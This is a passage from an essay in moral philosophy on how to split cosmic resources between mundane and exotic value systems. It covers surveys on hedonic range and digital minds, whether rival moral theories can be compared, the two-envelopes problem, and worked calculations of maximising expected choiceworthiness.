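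In a 2019 pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, respondents described their most and second most pleasurable experiences, rated each from 0 to 10, and estimated how many times more intense the first was. They did the same for pain. Of 110 responses, 97 remained after removing 13 that seemed to come from bots or people who weren't taking the questions seriously. The median ratio was 2 for both pleasure and pain. In the cleaned sample of 77 answers about pleasure, the middle half fell between 1.5 and 3.5, and the highest was 99. The ratings for the two pleasures were much closer together, with medians of 9.6 and 8.5, and 88% of respondents stated a ratio larger than their own ratings implied.

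Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out that it takes only six or seven doublings to cover a factor of 100. They also simulated people recalling experiences from a heavy-tailed distribution and from a bell curve, and the heavy-tailed one matched the answers better. They treated some doubtful answers cautiously, for example by leaving out ratios of 100 or more.

Even so, this is weak support for a large c. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the gap between first and second place tends to be unusually wide, so the same doubling may not repeat further down. Some respondents rated their second most intense experience above their most intense one, which suggests they found the arithmetic hard. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge that respondents may have exaggerated, and recommend a larger study. Most importantly, the survey measured how intense human experiences are, not what resources it would take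 to produce them.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, which appeared five months after *No Easy Eutopia*, is more cautious. It considers the claim that the most efficient uses of resources yield, on average, over a thousand times as much value per unit as the other positive uses that future people are likely to choose. Forethought warns against inferring this from the fact that most *possible* arrangements of matter are worthless. Most possible arrangements of matter are also not cars, yet General Motors reliably produces cars. Showing that the distribution has a heavy tail is not enough either, because the size of the gap depends on how heavy the tail is and where physics cuts it off.

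Some evidence counts against the idea that exotic uses produce more. We perceive light, sound and weight roughly on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step in sensation takes a larger increase in the stimulus than the last, and there are signs that pleasant feelings work similarly. But this might hold only within each kind of experience. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, but holding even one is vastly better than eating ice cream.

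Forethought also proposes a choice between two ways to spend ten years. In the first, every moment is as good as the best experiences of your life. In the second, you get three days of the best experience any mind could have, and the rest of the time is neither good nor bad. Three days is about a 1,200th of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first option treats the best possible experience as less than about 1,200 times as good as the best human ones. Many people would choose the first option, or at least hesitate. But they are judging an experience they can't imagine, with brains that did not evolve to maximise well-being. Forethought remains agnostic even assuming hedonism, and finds the question harder still on other accounts of well-being.

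*No Easy Eutopia* notes that if we are merely unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed, our expected distribution is fat-tailed. *Beyond Existential Risk* shows a problem with relying on this. Suppose we give some credence to the best uses being 1,000 times as good as typical ones, some to their being 100,000 times as good, and so on. Unless our credence falls at least a hundredfold with each hundredfold increase, the expected value of the best use is infinite. An argument that derives an infinite c from ignorance alone contains a mistake, and Forethought concludes that such comparisons give too much weight to theories on which the gains are extreme.

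A fat tail would also count against most exotic values. If only a few uses of a galaxy are close to the best, a value system that fills galaxies with the wrong thing loses nearly all of their potential value, however well it scales. If hedonists build bliss machines but an objective list theory is true, or objective list theorists build what they value but hedonism is true, the result may be worth very little. The fat tail therefore supports a larger share only for an exotic theory that is right about what is valuable.

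### Are pleasure and pain equally cheap?

An efficient way to produce pleasure might have an equally efficient counterpart for pain. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, compares hedonium with "dolorium", hardware optimised to produce as much pain as possible for its energy. By default, Shulman expects hedonium to produce as many units of pleasure per joule as dolorium produces units of pain, by symmetry. It is easier to cause a human terrible pain than rapturous joy, but the evolutionary argument about fires and meals would explain that without any deeper asymmetry.

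If Shulman is right, a galaxy could hold as much pain, at most, as it could pleasure. The efficiency of exotic uses would then be as much a reason to worry about who controls the galaxy as to give it to value systems that favor those uses.

Knutsson (2017) objects that the equation has no clear meaning. We couldn't say whether a joule can produce as many "fearons" (units of fear) as "pridons" (units of pride) without knowing what a unit of either was, and the same is true of pleasure and pain. One candidate for the unit is the smallest difference that a subject can notice. But a machine could produce enormous numbers of barely noticeable differences without suffering or enjoying itself very much, so this might seem the wrong unit. Knutsson adds that even if H and D were equal, the machine that produces pain might still be cheaper or easier to *build*.

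Others doubt that pleasure and pain are symmetrical. Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* (2022), suggests that we may be motivated mainly by the wish to be rid of bothersome needs. In that case, there may be no pleasure beyond complete contentment, and nothing to match the worst suffering. Moen (2012), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, finds that our intuitions conflict even on whether all pleasures and pains belong on a single scale. Knutsson's objection applies to more than the comparison with pain, because "well-being per unit of resources" also requires a unit of well-being. The argument from hedonic range needs such a unit, but the argument from cost of living doesn't, provided the digital life is just like the human one except that it uses fewer resources.

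### What experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 specialists in digital minds, 18 in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Participants estimated how much of the total welfare of digital minds, ten years after the first one, would come from minds with over 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. They did so on the assumption that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The most common answer was 0% and the median was 7.5%, but a minority gave high figures, which raised the mean to 23.1%.

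The doubters thought ten years was too short for the necessary breakthroughs, and that companies would see little profit in such minds. Some suspected welfare grows more slowly than computing power (a < 1 in the formula above). Others questioned whether "1,000 times a human's capacity" means anything. Those who gave higher figures mentioned faster hardware and the possibility that utilitarians would build such minds on purpose.

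These answers are evidence against hedonic range and giant minds as sources of extra value, at least in the near term. They are much weaker evidence about efficiency, because the question concerned the capacity of each individual. A billion happy minds that have human capacity but need few resources would not have counted, though they could be super-beneficiaries in Shulman and Bostrom's sense. In the same survey, the median participant expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind. Ten years is also a very short time when the question is how to use 20 billion galaxies.

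A more basic doubt is whether computers can have experiences at all. Caviola and Saad's participants gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will eventually create one. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. Mathers notes that some theories of consciousness seem to imply that only biological neurons can produce it. If one of these theories is right, hedonium on a computer chip would have no value to a hedonist.

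Preference accounts might avoid the problem, since a machine could have goals without feeling anything. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which mainly counts individuals rather than assessing their welfare, mentions that digital minds might have strong desires and few or no conscious experiences. But Caviola and Saad's participants gave a median probability of only 10% that a system incapable of experience could have welfare.

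Doubt about whether digital minds would be conscious reduces their expected advantage but does not necessarily remove it. If digital life required 1/120 as much energy as human life, someone who gave it only a 10% chance of being conscious would still expect it to produce 12 times as much well-being per unit of energy. Someone who gave it less than a 1 in 120 chance would expect less from digital minds than from humans.

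### Exotic values that don't aim at well-being

All of this evidence compares ways of producing well-being, so it can support the case only for exotic theories that value well-being. Many exotic values concern other things. Forethought mentions people who might want to collect cosmic resources as others collect stamps, or build endless temples to their god. The billionth temple may matter as much to them as the first, which would make their values as linear as a total utilitarian's. But neither more efficient computation nor superhuman bliss makes a temple worth more, and a galaxy full of empty temples scores zero in happy years per joule.

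## Can the value produced under rival theories be compared?

Suppose a single galaxy could be used to serve any of three rival theories of value. The first values human communities, the second values only pleasure, and the third values some pattern in matter that makes no sense to anyone now alive, like the forms that might fill the outermost shell of Nardo's utopia. The scores below are illustrative, with the best use of the galaxy under each theory set at 100.

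| Use of the galaxy | Human-community theory | Pleasure theory | Pattern theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human communities | 100 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pure pleasure | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| The pattern | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Each column of the table shows how the three uses compare on one theory. But the table doesn't show whether 100 points in one column are worth more than 100 points in another, and anyone who says that exotic values produce more needs to know that. Each use ranks first on its own theory and is nearly worthless on the other two, so the standard for comparing columns has to come from outside the table.

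"Exotic" also covers more than one theory. Pleasure and the pattern are both exotic, yet a hedonist would rather see the galaxy go to human communities, where people enjoy themselves, than to the pattern. The 99/1 split therefore no longer gives each side 99% of what it could have had. Dividing the exotic share equally between pleasure and the pattern gives each 49.5% of its potential, and dividing it among ten exotic rivals gives each less than 10%. If the argument from greater capacity works at all, it also applies among these rivals, so the exotic theory with the highest stakes should take the whole exotic share.

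### The case against comparing

A theory's own numbers can't serve as the standard for comparing it with other theories, because multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves its advice unchanged. MacAskill and colleagues call the sceptical argument that starts from this fact the "arbitrary unit argument". If a theory is nothing more than its ranking of options and gambles, then its unit has no definite size, and it makes no sense to say that a point on one theory is larger than, smaller than or equal to a point on another. Anyone who wants to compare theories therefore has to find something more in a theory than its ranking.

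*Uncertain Values* (Riedener 2021) collects several statements of the sceptical view. Edward Gracely compares total utilitarianism with a person-affecting version, on which failing to create a happy life is no loss. He doesn't see how anyone could say whether a small loss on the person-affecting view is more or less important than a large loss, in lives not created, on the total view, because there is "no abstract scale" of wrongness outside the theories. John Broome says that averaging total well-being with well-being per person would be like averaging a distance with a speed. James Hudson imagines someone who is unsure whether pleasure or self-realisation is the only thing of value. She is certain that one of the two is worthless, so Hudson thinks she must also be certain that they have no common measure.

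Brian Hedden objects that even natural-looking comparisons give absurd results. Suppose a unit of average well-being counts the same as a unit of total well-being, and we could raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. If average happiness starts at 1, the average falls by 0.5 while the total rises by 6 billion. MEC then favours the larger population for anyone who thinks total utilitarianism has more than about a 1 in 12 billion chance of being true. As before, changing the exchange rate only changes which choices each theory dominates.

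MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody would accept this kind of objection to a scientific hypothesis. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility outweighed everything else in the decision, but this was no reason to think the end of the world would be less bad than it seemed. The reply shows that high stakes are no objection to a comparison. But people could agree on how bad Teller's outcome would be and were unsure only of its probability, so his example doesn't help with comparing average and total utilitarianism, where the size of the stakes is in doubt.

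A better reply to the sceptics is that we compare moral views all the time. It makes sense to say that killing animals is a much graver wrong if they have rights as humans do than if they don't. In a starker example from Riedener, someone has 99% credence that only pleasure matters and 1% credence that only beauty does. They can give a million people long and happy lives at the cost of a small sketch by Paul Klee, or save the sketch and let the million live in agony. Given this person's uncertainty, it is surely better to sacrifice the sketch. If so, we can already make a very loose comparison between the theories, since the sketch can't matter more than 99 times as much on the beauty theory as the agony of a million people does on the pleasure theory.

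We can get similar limits on c, the value of one exotic unit in the two-theory example. Suppose someone has equal credence in the mundane and exotic theories. If they would keep the first mundane unit rather than put it to exotic use, they are committed to a c below 0.909. If they would give up the fiftieth mundane unit, they are committed to a c above 0.00004. The upper limit is more than 20,000 times the lower one. More seriously, both limits come from judgements about how to divide the resources, so they can't also justify the division. MacAskill and colleagues make a similar complaint about the philosopher Jacob Ross's suggestion that facts about what we should do under uncertainty determine how theories compare. They think the explanation runs the other way. If someone with 20% credence in demanding duties to the poor should give money away, that is because so much is at stake if those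 duties are real.

### Common ground

Ross and another philosopher, Andrew Sepielli, also suggested finding a pair of options that differ by the same amount on both theories and using that difference as a shared unit. It is hard to know when a difference is the same size on two theories. Sepielli once proposed that it is if the proportions match, but MacAskill and colleagues show why this fails.

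Suppose Annie and Betty are both 16, and we can give each of them nine more years of life. A utilitarian counts the years. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to people who have had less, might count the square root of each person's years. On both theories, saving the second girl is worth as much as saving the first, so the proportions match. Nine utilitarian units then equal one prioritarian unit, since √25 − √16 = 1. But if Annie and Betty are both 64, the same nine utilitarian units equal only about 0.54 prioritarian units, so the exchange rate nearly doubles even though neither theory has changed.

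The same thing happens with the mundane and exotic theories. At any point on the mundane curve, two consecutive tiny gains of equal size are worth practically the same, just as they are on the exotic theory. Matching the theories at the start of the curve gives a c of 10, while matching them after ten units gives a c of about 0.001.

Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, looks for shared content instead of shared proportions. Tarsney's example is Clara, who is certain that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does. On her first theory, in which she has credence p, only pleasure counts. On her second, beauty counts as well. If we call a unit of pleasure a hedon, and the amount of beauty that equals it on the second theory an aestheton, the expected value of an option is

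hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons

Clara has no doubts about pleasure, so she has no reason to think that a hedon is worth more on one theory than on the other.

This approach gives exotic values a much greater range if the exotic theory is the mundane theory plus further goods. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures, and suppose that an animal's life is worth half as much as a human's. A world of 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 on the first theory and 500 on the second. If we replace the animals with the digital minds that could fill 20 billion galaxies, the second number becomes enormous while the first stays at 100.

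Even without digital minds, total utilitarianism can outweigh a version that counts only people who already exist, if both theories give existing people the same value. MacAskill and colleagues calculated that a one-in-ten chance of humanity lasting as long as a typical mammal species gives an expected 10 to 20 trillion future people, compared with about 7 billion alive at the time. Total utilitarianism then determines almost every choice that affects the long-term future, even for someone who thinks it very unlikely to be true.

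This is the best argument for greater exotic range, but it depends on the two theories valuing the same thing for the same reason. A parent and a hedonist may both want a child to be happy, but the parent wouldn't accept a happier replacement. Tarsney recognises a similar limit. If Clara's belief in pleasure alone rested on one view of what morality is, and her belief in pleasure and beauty rested on a different one, there would be no obvious reason to think pleasure was equally valuable on both.

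It can also be unclear whether a theory gives some people's interests more weight than a rival theory does or gives other people's interests less. Tarsney discusses a theory that gives the interests of people below some threshold of well-being twice the weight of everyone else's. The theory's reasons may settle how it compares with utilitarianism. If the theory treats deprivation as an extra evil, beyond the suffering that deprivation causes, the badly off count for more than they do under utilitarianism. If the theory gives no reason, Tarsney suggests *rough comparability*, on which the badly off count for at least as much as they do under utilitarianism and at most twice as much.

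The mundane theory raises the same question. Perhaps the first human communities are worth what an exotic theorist would expect and later ones are worth less, in which case c is 10. Or perhaps the later ones are worth what the exotic theorist would expect and the first are worth more because they are home. If the two theories agree only about the hundredth unit, c is 0.00001. Rough comparability therefore leaves c uncertain by a factor of a million, though it confines Tarsney's threshold theory to a factor of two.

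Riedener's deeper objection is that if only pleasure has value, it is unclear what would make it true that pleasure would be worth exactly as much if beauty had value too. Tarsney notes elsewhere that we make assumptions like this whenever we act under ordinary uncertainty. For example, someone who doesn't know whether a button will save five people or kill ten assumes that the value of pleasure is the same either way. Riedener answers that the value is the same because it depends on features such as intensity and duration, which have nothing to do with the button. That explanation doesn't establish what pleasure would be worth under a different theory of value. Riedener seems right about the metaphysics, but Clara would still need a reason to prefer another exchange rate before changing her formula.

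The pattern theory has nothing in common with the human-community theory, so comparing them requires a bridge, meaning another theory that values both goods. If Clara also has some credence in a theory that values both pleasure and knowledge, she can use its exchange rate to compare the view that only pleasure matters with the view that only knowledge does. But the bridges have to give consistent exchange rates. Suppose that a unit of pleasure equals a unit of knowledge on one theory, a unit of knowledge equals a unit of beauty on a second, and a unit of beauty equals two units of pleasure on a third. Together, these rates imply that one unit of pleasure equals two. Some people may also think that two goods would be incomparable even if both had value, in which case they have no bridge between them. Nobody has a view about how many villages the pattern is worth, because nobody understands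 what is good about it.

Tarsney concedes that groups of comparable theories may be "few, small, and far between", but argues that they still defeat general scepticism, since values can be hard to compare even without moral uncertainty. Someone might think that duties to country and to family are incomparable, but no one infers from this that investors shouldn't calculate their expected returns. We can compare theories where there is a basis for it and use another method elsewhere. This is a good defence of comparing theories in general, but it doesn't show whether the mundane and exotic theories belong to the same group.

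### A chain of comparisons

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* uses a series of such links to compare the three versions of utilitarianism described earlier: unbounded, with only a ceiling, and with both a ceiling and a floor. The unbounded version and the version with only a ceiling treat bad things alike, since on both, twice as much suffering is twice as bad. The paper adds that if we keep lowering the ceiling, we approach strict negative utilitarianism, which plausibly agrees with ordinary utilitarianism about how bad suffering is. The two versions with a ceiling treat good things alike, because any reason for putting the ceiling at a certain height applies to both. We can therefore use the version with only a ceiling to compare the other two.

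In Forethought's illustrative figures, a "common-sense utopia" is a free and happy civilisation that stays within the solar system. This chain changes those figures as follows.

| Outcome | Unbounded | Ceiling only | Ceiling and floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −10,000 | −10,000 | −1 |

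The best feasible future is worth 10,000 times as much on the unbounded version as on either of the others. All three versions give the common-sense utopia nearly the same value, as one might hope if they differ mainly at enormous scales.

The choice of links can change which plan is better. Forethought compares the ambitious plan, which has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia, with a cautious plan that has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. Here we treat near-best as best and dystopia as worst, and give each of the three versions equal credence. If all three agree on the gap between extinction and the best future, the ambitious plan has an expected value of about −333, which is far worse than extinction, and the cautious plan about 0.5. With the chain in the table,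 the ambitious plan has an expected value of about 1,667 and the cautious plan about 167.

The chain thus supports a greater range for the exotic theory, but it only connects theories that differ about floors and ceilings. All three versions are about everyone's well-being, so each can be compared with the next. If the mundane theory has a low ceiling because it is about particular people and places, its ceiling has a different basis from the utilitarian's, and the chain doesn't connect the two theories.

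### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues want a standard that doesn't depend on shared content. They imagine Sophie, who thinks that everyone's welfare matters but that the welfare of her family and friends matters more. She then comes to believe that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might have decided that special relationships add nothing, so her family matters less than she thought, or that she should be "a brother to all", so strangers matter more than she thought.

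The first route leads to what MacAskill and colleagues call Benthamite utilitarianism, and the second to kinship utilitarianism. The two theories rank every option identically, but the kinship theory is an *amplified* version of the Benthamite one, meaning that every difference in value is larger. Both theories count killing someone as wrong because it reduces welfare, but the kinship theory counts a second wrong, the violation of a duty to a relative. It might be fitting for Sophie to feel disappointed if she reached the first theory, and to feel newly close to strangers if she reached the second. If this is right, a theory consists of more than its ranking, and the arbitrary unit argument fails.

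MacAskill and colleagues explain the difference by analogy with mass. Many people can make sense of a world with the same objects as ours, all twice as massive. The ratios between the objects' masses would be the same in both worlds, so the worlds must differ in a property that each object has by itself. If choiceworthiness is a property of this kind, every option has a definite amount of it under every theory, and all theories share one scale.

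On this account, Nardo's suggestion that exotic values have "objectively greater range" makes sense, but the existence of a scale is no evidence that the suggestion is true. The exotic theory now comes in many amplified versions, some with a c of 50 and others with a c of 0.005, and we have to decide which deserve the most credence. If Sophie used to give her family 1,000 times the weight of strangers, c is 1,000 times as large on the kinship version of her new view as on the Benthamite version. MacAskill and colleagues would decide between such versions using intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments, as is usual in ethics. These may rule out absurd amplifications, but it's hard to see how we could use them to estimate c to within a factor of ten.

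High-stakes versions of a theory can also dominate the expected stakes even when they are unlikely. Suppose someone divides their credence in the exotic theory, giving 99% to an ordinary version and 1% to a version with stakes 1,000 times as high. The expected stakes are then about eleven times those of the ordinary version alone. A defender of mundane values can do the same by giving 1% to a theory on which love for one's children is 1,000 times as important as most parents suppose.

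Riedener doubts that amplified theories are distinct. Suppose two people both think that only pleasure matters and agree about how much better any pleasure is than any other. One is extremely upset by a hangnail and proportionally more upset by everything worse. The other feels only mild disenchantment when masses of people are tortured, and even less about anything less bad. If amplified theories are distinct, at least one of these people is wrong about how much things matter. Riedener thinks that one is simply more emotional than the other. Sophie's case is harder to dismiss, because her two routes involve different reasons. But someone who has always been a hedonist has no earlier view to supply such reasons, and it is hard to say what believing the amplified theory would add for that person.

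### Comparisons that depend on the person

Riedener himself thinks that comparisons between theories follow from norms of reasonable belief, and don't describe anything independent of the person who is uncertain. Riedener suggests three such norms. *Simplicity* means preferring simpler sets of credences. *Conservatism* means changing our credences no more than new evidence requires. *Coherence* means preferring beliefs that support each other, including beliefs about why we were mistaken in the past.

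Someone who has always held mundane values might begin to take the exotic theory seriously. The simplest comparison is that a happy human life is worth the same on both theories, which makes the stakes on the exotic theory vast. But this person would then have to accept that they may have overlooked nearly everything of value. Riedener discusses a similar case, in which someone who believed only in pleasure starts to think that lies and broken promises are bad in themselves. If acts of kindness are worth the same on the old and new views, lies might be massively worse than this person suspected. Conservatism may therefore favour a comparison on which the new values are smaller, which in the first case means a smaller c.

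If this person had never thought about distant galaxies, they may have missed a large additional source of value, and coherence could favor a high c. It could instead favor a low c if they suspect that they were too impressed by large numbers.

A lifelong total utilitarian who begins to doubt the theory might reasonably arrive at yet another c, even with the same final credences. Riedener accepts this and holds that there need be no universal truth about how two theories compare. Constructivism can therefore support a greater exotic range for some people, but not the claim that the range is *objectively* greater. When a whole society has to decide, Riedener would apply the same norms from a neutral standpoint. If Albert values pleasure and Lydia values both pleasure and equality, the simplest assumption is that they agree about pleasure, which again requires them to have something in common.

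The philosopher Jennifer Carr has proposed doing without theories, which would leave no scales to match, only a person's credences about how much various things matter. But to decide how to divide galaxies, a person would still need an opinion about how much a galaxy of bliss matters compared with a living Earth. Someone who thinks it matters a thousand times as much will favour exotic use, and someone who thinks it matters half as much won't, so c is still needed, now as a direct judgement about value.

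### The two-envelopes problem

Even a person with definite credences about c can get contradictory answers. In the two-envelope puzzle, you choose an envelope knowing only that one contains twice as much money as the other. The other envelope seems equally likely to hold twice as much as yours or half as much, which makes it worth 1.25 times yours on average. But the same reasoning would have favoured your envelope if you had picked the other one.

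Suppose an exotic unit of value is equally likely to be worth 100 mundane units or 0.01 mundane units. If we measure in mundane units, the exotic unit is worth 50.005 on average. But if we measure in exotic units, the mundane unit is worth either 0.01 or 100, which also averages 50.005. Whichever unit we measure in, the other looks about 50 times as valuable on average.

| What we hold fixed | Values if the exotic unit is worth 100 mundane units | Values if it is worth 0.01 | Averages |
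|---|---|---|---|
| Mundane unit = 1 | Exotic 100, mundane 1 | Exotic 0.01, mundane 1 | Exotic 50.005, mundane 1 |
| Exotic unit = 1 | Exotic 1, mundane 0.01 | Exotic 1, mundane 100 | Exotic 1, mundane 50.005 |
| Sum of the two = 101 | Exotic 100, mundane 1 | Exotic 1, mundane 100 | Exotic 50.5, mundane 50.5 |

The rows use the same credences but differ in what we assume would change if we learned the true ratio. In the first row, we would revise only our view of how much exotic things matter. In the second, we would revise only our view of how much mundane things matter, and in the third we would revise both. An advocate of exotic values who calculates an expected c has therefore assumed that the mundane unit stays fixed.

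For comparisons between humans and animals, there is a good reason to fix the human unit, which is that we know suffering from our own case and wonder how much of the same thing happens in a chicken. A new discovery about chickens would change our estimate of their suffering, but it wouldn't change how much a toothache hurts. Similarly, when people discovered that ice was a form of water, they learned that the world contained more water than they had thought, but the water in their wells was the same as before. On this view, we are uncertain about the facts rather than about which moral theory is true. Fixing the chicken's unit would also have the strange result that, if there is any chance that chickens feel nothing, their unit might be worth zero, which would make human suffering infinitely important by comparison.

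The same solution works for digital minds, provided the mundane and exotic theories both value pleasure. We can fix the value of human pleasure and ask how much pleasure a machine could produce. This favours the exotic side, since even a small chance of very intense machine pleasure greatly raises the average.

But the solution doesn't carry over to theories that disagree about what matters. Even within one human life, there may be more than one value we could hold fixed. If a pleasure is equally likely to be worth twice as much as getting something you want or half as much, then each is worth 1.25 times the other on average. We have direct experience of both, so that experience doesn't tell us which to hold fixed. Even total and person-affecting utilitarianism may be hard to compare, though well-being seems to matter on both. Some people with person-affecting views value well-being only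 because it matters to the person who has it, and someone who never exists has no point of view from which anything could matter. These people would deny that the additional well-being total utilitarianism counts is more of what they value.

If each side fixes the unit it knows best, each concludes that the other should get the galaxy. People who have lived by mundane values fix the mundane unit and conclude that exotic values matter 50 times as much. Lifelong hedonists with the same credences about the ratio fix the exotic unit and conclude that mundane values matter more.

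## How much would exotic values get if we maximise expected value?

Suppose that someone has settled on a unit, by whatever standard, and so has a definite value for c. They have a credence of 0.5 in each theory and 100 units to divide. MEC then gives an exact answer. If mundane use gets r units and exotic use gets the other 100 − r, the expected choiceworthiness of the division is

0.5 × r/(r + 0.1) + 0.5 × c × (100 − r)

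Moving a sliver of resources from exotic to mundane use raises the first term at a rate of 0.5 × 0.1/(r + 0.1)² and lowers the second at a rate of 0.5 × c. The mundane rate falls as r grows, while the exotic rate never changes, so it pays to keep moving resources until the two rates are equal. The halves cancel, which leaves

0.1/(r + 0.1)² = c

and therefore

r = √(0.1/c) − 0.1

If c is above 10, the highest the mundane rate ever gets, this comes out negative, and mundane use gets nothing.

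| c | Exotic range ÷ mundane range | Units for mundane use | Units for exotic use | Mundane value, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00004 | 0.004 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.06 | 96.94 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 99.10 | 90% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.22 | 99.78 | 68% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

When c is 0.01, the two theories have almost the same range, and exotic use still gets 97 of the 100 units. It gets half of the units once its range reaches about 1/250 of the mundane range. As in the earlier calculation with Nardo's percentages, exotic values can get most of the cosmos without having a greater range.

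A greater range leaves less for mundane use. As c rises from 0.01 to 1, exotic use gains fewer than 3 units, but mundane value falls from 97% of its maximum to 68%. If the 100 units are 20 billion galaxies, mundane use goes from about 610 million galaxies to 43 million, and at c = 10 it loses even the Milky Way. The exact size of c therefore matters far more to defenders of mundane values than to defenders of exotic ones.

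The cut-off at 10 comes from the assumption that mundane values need 0.1 units, or 20 million galaxies, to get halfway to their ceiling. Few people's attachments extend that far. If one galaxy were enough, MEC would give mundane use only about 140,000 galaxies when the ranges are equal, but it would keep giving mundane use some galaxies until c reached 200 million. Mundane values that are easier to satisfy get less, but c has to be larger before they get nothing.

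### Two linear theories

Maximising expected value divides the resources here only because the mundane theory has diminishing returns. Suppose instead that we have equal credence in a hedonist theory, on which each unit is always worth 1, and a temple-building theory, on which each unit is always worth 1.01. Each unit then adds slightly more expected value if it is spent on temples, so all 100 units go to temples. If a unit spent on temples were worth 0.99, all 100 would go to hedonism instead. If the two were worth exactly the same, every division would have the same expected value.

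Being unsure about the rates doesn't make the allocation less extreme, because MEC depends only on their average. If we fix the value of a hedonist unit at 1 and think a unit of temples is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 2, the temple unit is worth 1.05 on average, so all the resources still go to temples.

Lloyd's work for the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that studies wellbeing, describes a donor in a similar position. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours future generations. Suppose that on each theory every dollar does as much good as the one before. MEC then recommends giving all her money to global health if a dollar does equal good in either cause, each judged by the theory that favours it, and all of it to future generations if a dollar does more than one and a half times as much good there. Splitting the money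 in proportion to her credences looks sensible, but Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that no account of moral uncertainty before theirs supports it.

MEC therefore doesn't match Nardo's wording, which suggests that more productive values get a larger share. Against a saturating rival, exotic values get nearly everything even when their range is no greater. Against a linear rival with the same credence, they get everything or nothing, depending on as little as a 1% difference in productivity. Nobody can estimate how rival theories compare to within a factor of ten, let alone 1%, so it would be alarming to allocate 20 billion galaxies this way.

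### The same advantage for mundane values

Nothing in the calculation favours exotic values as such. Leave c at 0.01, where the ranges are equal, and multiply every value on the mundane theory by 1,000. The two rates are now equal when

100/(r + 0.1)² = 0.01

so r is 99.9, and exotic use gets a tenth of a unit. Exotic use needed an increase of the same size, from c = 0.01 to c = 10, to take everything from mundane use.

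The extra 97 units raise mundane value by only about 3% of its maximum and reduce exotic value by 97% of its maximum. This allocation is still right under MEC, because each small mundane gain now counts for 1,000 times as much. Anyone who thinks that high exotic stakes justify giving up the Earth must also accept that high mundane stakes would justify leaving billions of galaxies to people who hardly want them.

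### Low credence and large populations

Credence and c do the same work in this calculation. For someone with credence p in the exotic theory, mundane use gets

r = √(0.1 × (1 − p)/(p × c)) − 0.1

Someone who is 99% sure of the mundane theory would still give exotic use 69 units if the ranges were equal, and 97 units if c were 1. The first result is easy to accept, since the remaining 31 units secure almost all the possible mundane value. But a larger c can always offset a lower credence in the exotic theory. At 1% credence, exotic use gets all the units once c reaches 990. At one in a million, it gets them all once c reaches about ten million.

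In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord show that something similar happens with the theories philosophers actually hold about population. They compare the total view with average views, person-affecting views, and views on which each additional person adds less value than the last. As the number of people involved grows, MEC comes to agree with the total view, given any nonzero credence in it.

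Under MEC, larger populations give the total view more influence in two ways. Suppose we could add one person whose life is good but below average. On the total view, the gain is the same however many people already exist. On the average view, the loss shrinks towards zero as the existing population grows. Under MEC, someone torn between the two views should therefore lean towards adding the person when the population is large and against it when the population is small, which is the opposite of what many people feel is right. When the choice is about human extinction or settling other planets, the stakes on the total view grow without limit as the possible population grows, while the losses on the rival views stay below some fixed amount.

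Greaves and Ord also check whether real populations are large enough. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people born each century. The present generation could give up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being, a loss equivalent to 7 million lives, to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. That would save 700 million lives in expectation. The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view, so a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough for the sacrifice to maximise expected value.

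In the space example, people settle 100,000 planets. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. The present generation gives up a tenth of its quality of life for a century. The ratio of benefit to sacrifice is then 100 million. With only 10 colonies lasting 1,000 years each, it would still be about 50.

Greaves and Ord's result doesn't cover theories that rank outcomes without specifying how much better one is than another, or theories on which some outcomes are incomparable. It also requires that theories can be compared in some way that doesn't change with population size. The worked numbers further require that both views give the same value to a change in an existing person's life. Rescaling the theories to give them equal influence makes it much harder for the total view to prevail, and whether it does depends on the details.

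Strictly, the view that prevails is usually a critical-level view, on which an extra life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold. Someone with 40% credence in the total view, whose threshold is zero, and 10% in a view with a threshold of α should act as if they had 50% credence in a view with a threshold of α/5. If the extra lives would fall below that threshold, then by the same reasoning we should leave the planets empty.

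A rival theory can also reduce the exotic share if the value it subtracts grows with the number of units in exotic use. In the earlier variant, the mundane theory subtracts 0.01 for each unit in abhorrent use. If exotic use counts as abhorrent, each exotic unit adds only c − 0.01 on balance. At c = 0.01 it adds nothing, and exotic use falls from 97 units to none.

Dividing the cosmos also differs from Greaves and Ord's cases, in which people now alive have to give something up. The formula for r doesn't depend on how many units there are, so if humanity could reach a million times as much, mundane use would still get 3.06 units at c = 0.01. Its *share* would shrink to almost nothing without any loss to mundane values. A large cosmos threatens mundane values only where mundane and exotic uses need the same resources, for instance if reaching distant galaxies in time meant using up what people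 on Earth live on.

### The charge of fanaticism

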